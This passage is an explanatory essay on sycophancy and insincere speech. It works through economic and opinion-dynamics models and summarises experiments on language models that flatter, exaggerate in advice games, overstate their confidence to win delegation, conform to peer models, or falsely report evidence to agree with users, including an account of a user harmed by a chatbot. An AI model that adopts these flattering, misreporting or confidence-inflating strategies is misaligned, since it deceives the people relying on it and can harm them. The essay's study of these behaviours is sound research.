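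It is hard to conclude that chatbots flatter to look kind while people flatter to please the listener, because speakers with either goal will often use the same words, such as "amazing". Multiple-choice answers may not separate the two goals well, and Murthy and colleagues accept that the weights in a model this complex can be hard to estimate reliably. They had also told the systems to please, and they suggest repeating the test on systems trained to be sycophantic.

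The other experiment followed two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on human or synthetic preferences. Their weights on kindness and truth changed most in the first quarter of this training. Models trained on human ratings that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness put more weight on kindness than models trained on synthetic data aimed at truthfulness and following instructions. The two families still differed whichever data they were trained on, so much of a chatbot's tact may come from its earlier training.

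These weights describe praise, but sycophancy also includes agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a chatbot can adopt a user's position without complimenting her, or compliment her while disagreeing, and cites evidence that praise and agreement have separable mechanisms inside language models. A chatbot with a low weight on kindness in the cake scenarios could still agree with a user whenever she insists that she is right.

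Language models also have trouble in the listener's role. *TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether they understand white lies. They were good at spotting a lie that contradicted something explicit in the story, but much worse at explaining in their own words that the speaker had lied to be kind.

Every scenario in the polite-speech task states the speaker's true opinion as a number of hearts or stars, so the fitted weights measure how far a language model's answer departs from an opinion the experimenter supplied. When a user asks a chatbot about her own manuscript, nobody supplies an opinion. To tell whether the praise was insincere, a researcher first has to find out whether the chatbot had an opinion of the manuscript.

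## When does it pay a speaker to repeat the listener's opinion?

The models of polite speech take Bea's kindness as given and measure it. Economists start with what Bea stands to gain from Ann and work out what she will say to get it. They also assume that Ann can follow the same reasoning. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. In equilibrium, Bea says whatever serves her best given how Ann interprets her, and Ann interprets her correctly given what Bea tends to say. Flattery therefore persists only if Bea gains from it even though Ann knows about it.

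### An adviser who aims too high

The standard starting point is cheap talk, communication in which messages carry no direct penalty or reward and nobody can verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis in 1982. Suppose the quality of Ann's manuscript is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Bea knows the number, but Ann doesn't. Ann must decide how ambitious a publisher to approach, measured on the same scale. She wants her choice to match the quality, while Bea wants her to aim 0.12 higher, perhaps because Bea would enjoy having a famous friend. Each woman's loss is the square of the distance between Ann's choice and the choice that woman prefers.

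Bea can't just state the number, because if Ann took it at face value, Bea would add 0.12. If Ann expected this and subtracted 0.12, Bea would add 0.24, and so on. But Bea can say something less precise. Suppose she says "weak" when the quality is below some threshold *t* and "strong" when it is above.

1. After "weak", Ann knows only that the quality is between 0 and *t*, so she chooses the middle, *t*/2.
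2. After "strong", she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2.
3. If the quality is exactly *t*, Bea must be indifferent between the two messages, or she would want to move the threshold. Her favourite choice, *t* + 0.12, must therefore lie halfway between Ann's two choices: *t* + 0.12 = (1 + 2*t*)/4.
4. Multiplying by 4 gives 4*t* + 0.48 = 1 + 2*t*, so *t* = 0.26.

Ann chooses 0.13 after "weak" and 0.63 after "strong". Bea calls almost three quarters of manuscripts strong, including many that are below average.

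Equilibrium cannot support a third message. The same reasoning at each threshold makes every interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, but the whole range has length 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, equilibrium cannot support even two messages, and Bea's words carry no information. At any bias there is also an equilibrium in which Bea babbles and Ann ignores her.

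Bea's bias makes her vague in the two-message equilibrium, but she doesn't have to lie, because "below 0.26" and "above 0.26" are both true when she says them. The model doesn't determine which words she uses. If she calls everything above 0.26 "a masterpiece" and Ann knows this, Ann understands the phrase to mean "above 0.26", much as a visitor who knows the custom understands "Madam is not at home" to mean that she isn't receiving visitors.

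Ann's suspicion also hurts Bea. Bea's average loss is about 0.050 with two messages, but would be only 0.014 if she could bind herself to telling the exact truth.

### Language models in Bea's position

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave this role to eight language models. Each model received the true state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and had to send one short message. They collected 39,569 messages and measured how much these revealed about the state, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the state to the nearest twentieth of the range). The averages below exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often.

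| Bias | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The language models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed far more than the theory allows. Human subjects in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal too much. The models simply stated the true quality plus the bias. If the quality was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, the typical message was 0.62. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made a negligible difference.

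Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as near-full revelation, because the receiver in their analysis learns each sender's habits from the data and subtracts the bias, so exaggerating gains the sender nothing. But a naive Ann who heard "0.62" would believe something false and choose exactly what Bea wanted. The same message can therefore be a transparent code or a successful lie, depending on the listener. It is also unclear whether the language models asserted anything about the quality, since a bare "0.62" could be a recommendation.

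In another condition, the researchers told the language models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. They also had no good reason to use it unprompted, because vagueness would have left them worse off than exaggeration against a receiver who had already learned their habits. The experiment does not show what they would do when vagueness is the better strategy.

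A more basic limitation for our purposes is that the speaker in this game wants the listener to take a particular action, so Bea pushes Ann upwards whatever Ann already thinks. A speaker who wanted approval would instead flatter a proud author and commiserate with a gloomy one.

### Paid to agree

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a firm can create such a speaker by accident. Complex jobs are hard to write into a contract, so employers often rely on a supervisor's judgement of how well someone has worked (Prendergast, 1999). The supervisor then needs something to judge the work against.

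Suppose Ann now runs a small publishing house and employs Bea to work out how many pages to cut from a manuscript. Nobody will find out the right number. Ann has a rough estimate and wants Bea to read carefully, so she pays Bea more the closer Bea's answer is to hers. This gives Bea a reason to read carefully, because a careful reader will usually get closer to the right number, and therefore to Ann's estimate. But it also rewards Bea for finding out what Ann thinks, as *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out in its summary of the model.

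Say Bea starts with no idea of the answer. Her reading suggests 10 pages, with a variance of 1 (the average squared error). Ann's estimate has a variance of 4 around the truth. Bea hears a rumour that Ann is thinking of 4 pages, and such rumours miss Ann's actual estimate with a variance of 5. Bea therefore has two clues about the number she will be paid for matching:

- Her reading puts the truth near 10, so Ann's estimate should be near 10 too, with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.
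- The rumour puts Ann's estimate at 4, also with a variance of 5.

The clues are equally reliable, so her best guess is the average, and she reports 7.

Bea doesn't believe that the answer is 7. The rumour is useful evidence about the manuscript, because Ann's opinion is informative, but its variance as evidence about the truth is 4 + 5 = 9. Weighting each clue by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of (10 + 4/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 9.4. Of the three pages between Bea's own reading and her answer, 0.6 of a page reflects what she learned from her boss's opinion, and the other 2.4 are a misreport. Someone who saw only that her answer had moved towards Ann's could not separate the two.

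Bea's insincere report leaves Ann with a less reliable estimate. Suppose Ann's own estimate really is 4. If Bea had reported her reading of 10, Ann would have combined the two numbers to get 8.8, with a variance of 0.8. If Ann hears 7 and knows exactly how Bea arrives at her reports, her best estimate is 6.4, with a variance of 2.4. If she is naive and takes 7 to be Bea's own reading, she also arrives at 6.4, but thinks the variance is 0.8. In this example, knowing how Bea reports doesn't improve Ann's estimate. It only lets her see that the estimate is less reliable, because she can't tell how much of the 7 came from the manuscript and how much from the rumour.

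If Ann paid Bea a flat wage instead, Bea would have no reason to slant her report, but she would also have no financial reason to read carefully. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts so that their workers stay honest, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Even if Ann dislikes flattery, she may cause it by trying to reward effort.

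Weakening incentives is not always the solution, however. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for promotion and find that these employees agree with their supervisor too much when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. The firm may then respond by raising the reward for winning. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn that when supervisors favour some workers over others, monitoring the supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men.

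Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to the original model. If Bea knew for certain that Ann's estimate was 4, she would report 4 without reading the manuscript, so Ann should hide her opinion until Bea has reported. Yet most bosses with yes-men make their opinions obvious. The post suggests that these bosses may want agreement more than information, either to display dominance or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

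Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model of ingratiation is closer to this kind of flattery than a model in which agreement is a side effect of measuring effort. The worker adopts the manager's opinions to make himself more attractive to the manager, who may in turn favour some employees.

### Wanting to look clever

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to look able and doesn't care what anyone does with her advice. She leans towards what people expect even when the truth comes out afterwards, so this doesn't happen only because nobody ever learns the right number of pages.

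Suppose Bea predicts whether books will succeed. A good critic's private impression is right 90% of the time and a poor critic's 60% of the time. Ann and Bea both give a credence of 0.5 to Bea being a good critic and 0.5 to her being a poor one, so they expect her impression to be right 75% of the time. If Ann thinks Bea reports her impressions honestly, a correct prediction raises Ann's credence that Bea is a good critic to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

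Now suppose a celebrated author publishes a new book, and everyone gives it a 90% chance of success. Bea's impression is that it will flop. This divides the odds of success by 3, from 9:1 to 3:1, so even Bea thinks it will probably succeed.

| Bea predicts | Chance she is right | Average credence that she is a good critic |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| Failure | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30 |

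Bea predicts success, as she would have if she had liked the book. Ann can work this out, so in equilibrium she learns nothing from the prediction. With these numbers, Bea can credibly report her impression only if the shared credence in success is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, when both already lean heavily toward one outcome, her advice is useless, even though a warning would be most valuable then.

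Bea's prediction that the book will succeed is sincere, since she thinks success is 75% likely. But she has kept from Ann that her own reading pointed the other way. She would be making an insincere assertion if Ann asked what she herself had thought of the book and she answered "I loved it".

If an expert can form only two possible impressions, honesty is possible when opinion is fairly balanced. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when impressions can vary continuously, complete honesty about them is impossible except in special cases. An expert fears that an extreme report will make her seem poorly informed, so she moderates it. If errors are normally distributed and the listener expects honesty, she does best to report her final estimate as if it were her raw impression. For example, if everyone expects a book to deserve 5 out of 10, Bea's impression is 9, and the two are equally reliable,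 her estimate is 7. She then claims that her impression was 7.

An informed Ann would see through this, so it can't be an equilibrium either. This version always has an equilibrium in which Bea says only whether her impression was above or below what people expected. Bea is vague again, though this time she and Ann don't disagree about what Ann should do.

### When it pays to disagree

Some speakers gain by disagreeing with the listener. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, consider a worker who alone knows how accurate his information is. He may defy an instruction so that others think he is able, since a worker with poor information would have more reason to defer. They also give an innocent explanation for yes-men. An instruction contains information, so a sensible person takes it into account even when his own evidence points the other way, as Bea did with 0.6 of a page.

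Ottaviani and Sørensen find that whether a speaker exaggerates or moderates her view can depend on what the listener thinks the speaker is reporting. Suppose experts know their own ability. If Ann expects Bea's final estimate, Bea wants to exaggerate it, because abler experts rely less on common opinion and so tend to hold more extreme views. If Ann expects Bea's raw impression, Bea still wants to moderate it, though less so the abler she is.

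Ann therefore can't protect herself just by distrusting people who agree with her. A critic who pans a popular book may think it is bad, or he may want Ann to think he forms his own opinions.

### Two advisers competing for approval

A listener might do better to consult two advisers and choose between them. Companies that train chatbots often do something like this by showing people two answers to the same question and rewarding the one they prefer. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) apply their model to this case in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. One adviser is an expert who knows the answer, and the other is a quack who knows nothing, so anything he asserts is a bluff. Each wants only to be chosen, and the listener wants to choose the expert.

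Let the answer be a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Ann has a hunch that is never off by more than 0.5, with all errors up to that size equally likely. She can therefore reject any answer more than 0.5 from her hunch. If this leaves only one of the two answers she was given, she has found the expert. If it leaves both, she has no further evidence for choosing between them.

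Suppose she then tosses a coin. The quack's best policy is to say whatever Ann is most likely to find plausible. An answer of 0 is plausible half the time and an answer of 1 only a quarter, so he prefers 0, the middle answer. Economists call this pandering, and Hörner and Onuchic interpret it as sycophancy because the evaluator is already disposed to accept such answers. But always saying 0 can't be an equilibrium, because the quack would reveal himself as a quack.

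In the equilibrium that is best for Ann, she breaks ties in favour of the more extreme answer just often enough to cancel the advantage of a middle answer. A quack who says 0 then wins in about 42% of the cases where his answer is plausible, and one who says 1 wins in about 83%, but both win about 21% of the time overall. The quack therefore has no reason to pander and gives answers with the same distribution as the true ones, while the expert does best to tell the truth.

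Ann picks the expert 79% of the time, and in this model neither a debate between the advisers nor any more elaborate procedure would improve on that. She learns the answer for certain in 58% of cases. That share would rise to 77% if her hunch were never off by more than 0.25, so listeners who already know more are more likely to learn the exact answer.

The quack panders again, avoiding the extremes, if true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle or if Ann trusts him more at the start. If she thinks the first adviser is twice as likely as the second to be the expert, a quack in the first position keeps his answers between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas a quack in the second position still uses the whole range. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing the corresponding prediction about chatbots, that a trusted system which doesn't know the answer will make safer and more agreeable mistakes than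 a distrusted one.

Hörner and Onuchic show that choosing between two answers can keep a knowledgeable adviser honest, but people may not choose in the way this requires. In a tie, Ann must favour the extreme answer at the right rate, even though she gains nothing by it. She must also want to find the expert. If she instead rewards whichever answer she agrees with, the quack has a strong reason to pander. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that the people whose preferences are used in training reward answers that match their beliefs.

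### Overstating one's confidence

An adviser can also win business by misreporting how sure she is. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user decides for each of a series of tasks whether to do it herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and sees how well it performs only on the tasks she delegates.

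Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report. The agent would then overstate its chances of success, because it would face no penalty for overconfidence. In some equilibria the agent also understates its chances, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chances, so any misreport had to come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, where it would probably succeed, and on 56% of hard tasks, where it would probably fail. For a user who knows she is dealing with this agent, a confident report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, almost the same as praise from the kind Bea of the first section, who called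 half of the work she disliked good. A report of low confidence is about 26 times as likely on a hard task as on an easy one, so the agent's admissions of doubt are informative.

On real mathematics questions, the language model had to estimate how likely it was to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82%, and it was right 73% of the time. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. When the model claimed to be at least 90% sure, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time within it.

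Using the misreporting rates from the first experiment, the researchers calculated that a naive user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported, 71% of that loss would remain, because knowing a speaker's habits doesn't recover the information her words left out. Ann had the same problem with Bea's 7 pages.

### Learning the wrong lesson from approval

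The speakers so far understand what earns them approval. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an agent that learns from feedback but misunderstands it, in a way that no amount of data can correct. It goes round a loop:

1. The agent behaves in some way and receives feedback.
2. Out of all the explanations it is able to represent, it adopts the one that fits this feedback best, even if none of them is right.
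3. It does whatever would be best if that explanation were true.

If the third step leads back to the behaviour in the first, the agent is in what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where its behaviour produces the evidence that seems to justify that behaviour.

Suppose Bea can't conceive of people approving of something inaccurate. She praises Ann's manuscript, and Ann is delighted. Bea can only conclude that her praise was accurate, so she praises the next manuscript too. She can't discover her mistake by praising more manuscripts, because the authors are delighted every time.

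Xu and colleagues find that, depending on the rewards, an agent that confuses approval with accuracy can become permanently sycophantic or keep switching between behaviours. They report that models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families showed the predicted patterns in experiments, behaving safely only within narrow ranges of rewards.

This doesn't fully support their broader claims. They call sycophancy and similar failures "structural necessities", but the failures are necessary only if the agent has the mistaken picture. Proving that such an agent would flatter people doesn't show that chatbots have that picture. They also claim that safety depends on the agent's prior beliefs and not on the size of its rewards, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the behaviour changes with the rewards.

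Even so, the loop offers an explanation of sycophancy that the earlier models don't. The reader at the publishing house believes the answer is 9.4 but says 7, which is a misreport. The Bea who learned from authors' delight has come to believe the manuscripts are good, so her praise is an honest mistake. We can't tell from Xu and colleagues' framework which Bea a chatbot resembles, because it represents the agent's beliefs about feedback but not its beliefs about the manuscript.

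## What happens in a group whose members state opinions they do not hold?

When Bea reported a page count closer to Ann's estimate than the one she believed, she misled one person. In a group, several people hear each misreport, adjust their opinions to it and pass the result on.

Most models of this process build on a rule that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round she replaces it with a weighted average of her own opinion and the ones she hears. The weights are how closely she listens to each person. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, the group normally comes to agree on one number.

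People who average like this don't notice when the same information reaches them twice by different routes, but as a crowd they can still be accurate. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, describes a fair where 787 people privately guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Eger also cites Golub and Jackson's result that averaging leads large groups to the truth as long as nobody has too much influence. The result also assumes that people's initial opinions don't all err in the same direction and that everyone says what they think.

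### Thinking 0.8 and saying 0.5

Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, dropped the assumption that people state their true opinions. They had in mind Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave a wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. Some subjects said afterwards that the rest of the group had convinced them, while others had known the answer was wrong but felt uncomfortable disagreeing. The model includes both kinds of influence by giving each person a true opinion and a stated one.

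Suppose Ann and Bea are judging a stranger's manuscript for a prize. Bea thinks it deserves 0.8 and Ann thinks it deserves 0.2. Bea dislikes misrepresenting her opinion, but she also dislikes standing out. If *x* is her true opinion, *q* the opinion she hears from the group (here just Ann) and *s* what she says, she chooses *s* to minimise

(1 − δ)(*s* − *x*)² + δ(*s* − *q*)².

The number δ is her degree of conformity. Her best choice is to state *s* = (1 − δ)*x* + δ*q*. If she cares equally about honesty and fitting in (δ = 0.5), she says 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

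Ann can learn only from what Bea says. Suppose that Ann always states her true opinion, and that each woman gives equal weight to her own opinion and the one she hears.

1. Ann averages her own 0.2 with Bea's stated 0.5 and moves to 0.35. If Bea had been frank, Ann would have moved to 0.5.
2. Bea knows her own true opinion, so she averages 0.8 with Ann's 0.2 and moves to 0.5.
3. In the next round Bea says 0.425, halfway between her new opinion and Ann's. Ann moves to about 0.39 and Bea to about 0.43.
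4. They eventually agree on 0.4.

By the end Bea is sincere, since she both believes and says 0.4. Buechel and colleagues prove that true and stated opinions always become equal if the opinions settle and everyone influences everyone else. Two frank judges would have agreed on 0.5, but Bea's early misreports reduced the influence of her own view, even on herself.

| Bea's conformity (δ) | What she first says | Her share of influence | Where they agree |
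|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

In the last row, Bea is a contrarian who gains influence by exaggerating her disagreement. (She can award more than full marks in this model.) If she exaggerated too much, the opinions would never settle.

In general, a person's influence is proportional to (1 − δ) times her centrality, a measure of how much attention she gets, directly and through others. Her influence therefore falls as she conforms more and rises as others conform more. If everyone conforms equally, nobody gains or loses influence. If Ann had also had a δ of 0.5, they would have started by saying 0.6 and 0.4 and would still have met at 0.5, but more slowly.

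### Who should give way

Conformity can make a group more accurate, depending on who conforms. Buechel and colleagues give an example with two people, whom we can imagine as a famous novelist and an unknown critic. If both are frank, the novelist's first opinion gets a weight of 0.8 in the consensus and the critic's gets 0.2. The novelist is the worse judge, with an error variance of 6 to the critic's 4. The consensus has an expected squared error of 0.8² × 6 + 0.2² × 4 = 4, the same as the critic's alone.

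If the critic conforms with a δ of 5/9, her weight falls to 0.1 and the error rises to 4.9. If instead the novelist conforms with a δ of 5/6, the novelist's weight becomes 0.4 and the critic's 0.6, and the error falls to 2.4, the lowest possible under any weighting of their opinions. More conformity from one member lowers the error of the consensus if her influence times her error variance exceeds that error.

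A group benefits if people hold back when they have more influence than their judgement deserves. In practice, the critic probably gives way to the novelist more often than the reverse.

Misreporting to fit in also does limited damage here, because it only changes the weights. If nobody is a contrarian, the consensus stays between the lowest and highest opinions sincerely held at the start.

### Honest data about the wrong treatment

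In the 1720s, the physician Charles Maitland knew that variolation, an early form of inoculation, protected against smallpox, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses his case to introduce a model in which people conform in their actions.

Each doctor chooses between treatment A, which works half the time, and treatment B, which works slightly more often. When choosing, she adds *k* to a treatment's expected success rate for every neighbour in the network who used it last time, and subtracts *k* for every neighbour who used the other. She tries her choice on several patients, shares the results with her neighbours and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The doctors report their data truthfully and never state opinions, so the model contains no insincere assertions, and the wish to conform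 distorts only the choice of treatment.

Suppose she believes that B works 55% of the time and A works 50%. If *k* is 0.1, she will use A as soon as one more neighbour uses A than B. If *k* is 0.0005, nine neighbours using A couldn't make her switch.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran about 10,000 simulations for each setting, on random networks of ten doctors with these success rates. The whole group ended up using the better treatment 96% of the time when *k* was 0.0005, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when *k* was 0.1. At a *k* of 0.5, groups with more treatments to choose from did about as well as chance, finding the best of three 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

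The honest data don't correct the group's choice because a treatment that nobody uses produces no data. Doctors can also disagree privately forever, which the previous model rules out for a connected group. When *k* was 1, all ten doctors ended up using the same treatment in 99% of simulations, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In networks of two tight cliques with one link between them, the cliques often settled on different treatments. A doctor on that link could know that the other clique was right and still not switch.

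Conformity does less harm when the difference between the treatments is large. Weatherall and O'Connor also cite an experiment in which people who were told the task was important and could earn money for correct answers conformed less on easy questions but more on hard ones.

They contrast their results with an earlier model by Mohseni and Williams, in which people distort what they say. One person at a time draws evidence from the world and then states an opinion, partly to match earlier statements. The listeners allow for the chance that the speaker is only conforming, and in the long run they always reach the truth. This may be partly because speakers keep collecting evidence whatever they say. By contrast, Maitland's colleagues could learn about variolation only if somebody performed it.

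### Misreporting to deceive

Someone who wants to mislead a group has no reason to move towards its opinion. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, represent her as a "campaigner", who states the same false number in every round. In an averaging model where everyone listened to her, at least indirectly, she would eventually bring them all to her number, because she is the only one who never changes it.

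Listeners have two defences against insincere opinions. They ignore any opinion too far from their own, a rule called "bounded confidence", and they give some weight to evidence from the world.

Suppose the truth is 0.1. Fifty truth-seekers repeatedly average all opinions within 0.2 of their own, including their own, and then move halfway from that average to the truth. If 25 campaigners keep saying 0.3, the truth-seekers settle at *x* = 0.15, the solution of *x* = 0.5 × (50*x* + 25 × 0.3)/75 + 0.5 × 0.1. If the campaigners say 0.7 instead, truth-seekers near the truth ignore them, because 0.7 is too far from their own opinions, and settle at 0.1.

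Douven and Hegselmann simulated this a thousand times for each case, starting from random opinions, and added up the truth-seekers' squared errors over 50 rounds. The average total was 15.8 without campaigners and rose to 21.5 when campaigners told a subtle lie (0.3), but it stayed at about 15.8 when they told a blatant one (0.5 or 0.7). Even the campaigners who said 0.3 rarely converted anyone to that number, and mostly kept people from reaching the right one.

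Blatant lies can still do harm through honest intermediaries. Douven and Hegselmann add "free riders", who say what they believe but form their beliefs by averaging the opinions around them, without consulting the evidence. When people listen to opinions up to 0.4 away from their own, campaigners at 0.7 are too far from the truth-seekers to influence them directly. But the free riders listen to both groups, settle between them and pull the truth-seekers away from the truth.

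A conformist's misreport shrinks as the group comes to agree, but a campaigner's never changes. Listeners who ignore distant opinions are partly protected against a campaigner but not against a conformist, because her misreports are always closer to their opinions than her honest view would be. Combining the two models suggests that conformity could sometimes increase a person's influence. If Ann, at 0.2, listened only to opinions within 0.4 of her own, she would dismiss Bea's honest 0.8 but take some notice of the 0.5 that Bea states instead.

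However, the campaigner has no private opinion in the equations, only a number she repeats. Such people are "radicals" in earlier versions of the model. Someone who stubbornly believed the false number would have the same effect, so the model shows what a fixed falsehood does to a group, whether or not the person repeating it is lying.

### Language models discussing a user's claim

Developers sometimes have several language models discuss a question in the hope that they will correct one another. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophancy instead makes the models stop disagreeing before they reach the right answer, and leaves them less accurate than a single model. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), such conformity is one of three separate ways discussion worsens reasoning, so a bad result doesn't prove that the models were conforming.

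Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, tested whether warning participants about one another helps. Six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, considered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and mathematics. For each question, a user claimed that a particular wrong answer was right. Each model first judged the claim "correct" or "incorrect" on its own. Over several rounds, it then saw the others' verdicts and could change its own.

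The researchers had measured each model's sycophancy on separate questions. They asked a question neutrally, noted the model's answer, and then checked how often the model endorsed a user who gave a different, wrong answer. They used these and related scores to label each model, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and in some discussions showed the labels to the other participants. In the terms used earlier, the labels were meant to turn naive listeners into informed ones.

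Accuracy tended to fall as the discussion went on without the labels, but with them it rose and then levelled off. The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points. Kasprova and colleagues report the largest gain, 22 points, for the smallest Llama model. On 15 new subjects, the same labels raised the majority's accuracy by 14 points.

These gains call for some caution because the user was always wrong, so a group that rejected everything the user said would have scored 100%. The explanation of the labels also mentioned "the user's incorrect stance" in past cases, which may have hinted that this user was wrong too. Random labels generally reduced sycophancy less than the real ones, so a hint is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But without a test in which the user is right, we can't tell how much the labels improved the models' judgement and how much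 they just made the models more suspicious of users. The models were also small by current standards.

The experiment also does not separate a changed belief from a changed statement. The researchers asked for each model's neutral answer only before the discussion, and after that they recorded only one-word verdicts. A model that switched to the user's side may have yielded without changing its belief, or it may have taken the five other verdicts as evidence, like the subjects whom Asch's stooges convinced. In terms of Bea's prize judging, the experiment records *x* once, at the start, and then only *s*.

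### Asking the models in private

Other experiments do compare what models say in a group with what they say privately. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 16 of the 20 participants in each discussion privately opposed the group's norm. Depending on the language model, 64% to 94% of these dissenters conformed in public. But the researchers had assigned the private beliefs, so a participant that conformed was abandoning a role, which may differ from hiding an opinion of its own.

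*Phantom Consensus* (2026) first asks each participant for a private decision. It then shows them ambiguous public signals and asks for a public decision and a guess at what the others privately think. If the participants guess wrongly, they can all publicly agree on something that their private decisions don't support.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses questions that require an intermediate fact to answer. It examines models' internal numerical activations to test whether a model that has given in to a unanimous majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer so that it couldn't reread it, models that had given in still represented the fact in all four systems tested. The paper calls this a represented premise, not a belief.

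Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often the models gave in. In one small Qwen model, the rate rose from 8% to 89%. Participants in the six-model study never saw their own previous verdicts, and they might have given in less often if they had.

Most earlier studies that compared models' public stances with their private answers found models agreeing in public while keeping their own view in private, according to *Believed but Not Said* (2026). That paper makes the comparison at every turn while misinformation spreads through a group, and also finds the reverse. In most cases where a participant privately adopted the false answer, it never said so in the discussion.

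## Can a chatbot that agrees with its user mislead a perfectly rational user?

Early in 2025 an accountant called Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases of "AI psychosis", or delusional spiraling, in which the user's credence in something false keeps rising as the conversation goes on.

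Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) concluded that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated conversations between such a chatbot and a perfectly rational user.

### One round of conversation

Suppose Ann takes her manuscript to a chatbot instead of to Bea. The manuscript is bad, but Ann starts with even odds that it is good. The evidence comes from test readers, each of whom finishes a good manuscript with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The conversation proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

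1. Ann says either that the manuscript is good or that it is bad. She chooses at random in proportion to her credence, so if her credence that it is good is 0.7, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two new readers.
3. It tells Ann whether one of them finished.
4. Ann updates her credence by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot has two strategies for the third step. The impartial strategy is to pick one of the readers at random and report truthfully. The sycophantic strategy is to report whatever would most raise Ann's credence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true. If Ann says that the manuscript is good and neither reader finished it, a sycophantic chatbot claims that one of them did.

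In each round the chatbot uses the sycophantic strategy with probability π, its sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that this rate is 50% to 70% for a range of leading language models. In Chandra and colleagues' running example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and the evidence is the day's headlines.

The chatbot needs no belief about the manuscript, and it does not aim to convince Ann that the manuscript is good. If she changes her mind, it agrees with her new view. It is insincere only about the readers. It has their true results and sometimes reports the opposite, which would make it a liar. But it would have made the same report whatever the reader had done, so by Stokke and Fallis's test it is also bullshitting.

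### Twelve agreements

A naive Ann is certain that π is 0, so she assumes every report is about a randomly chosen reader. Each report of a reader who finished multiplies her odds that the manuscript is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report of one who gave up divides them by 1.5. If she hears of 12 more readers finishing than giving up, her odds go from 1:1 to about 130:1, a credence of just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues count this as a "catastrophic" spiral because someone so sure might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

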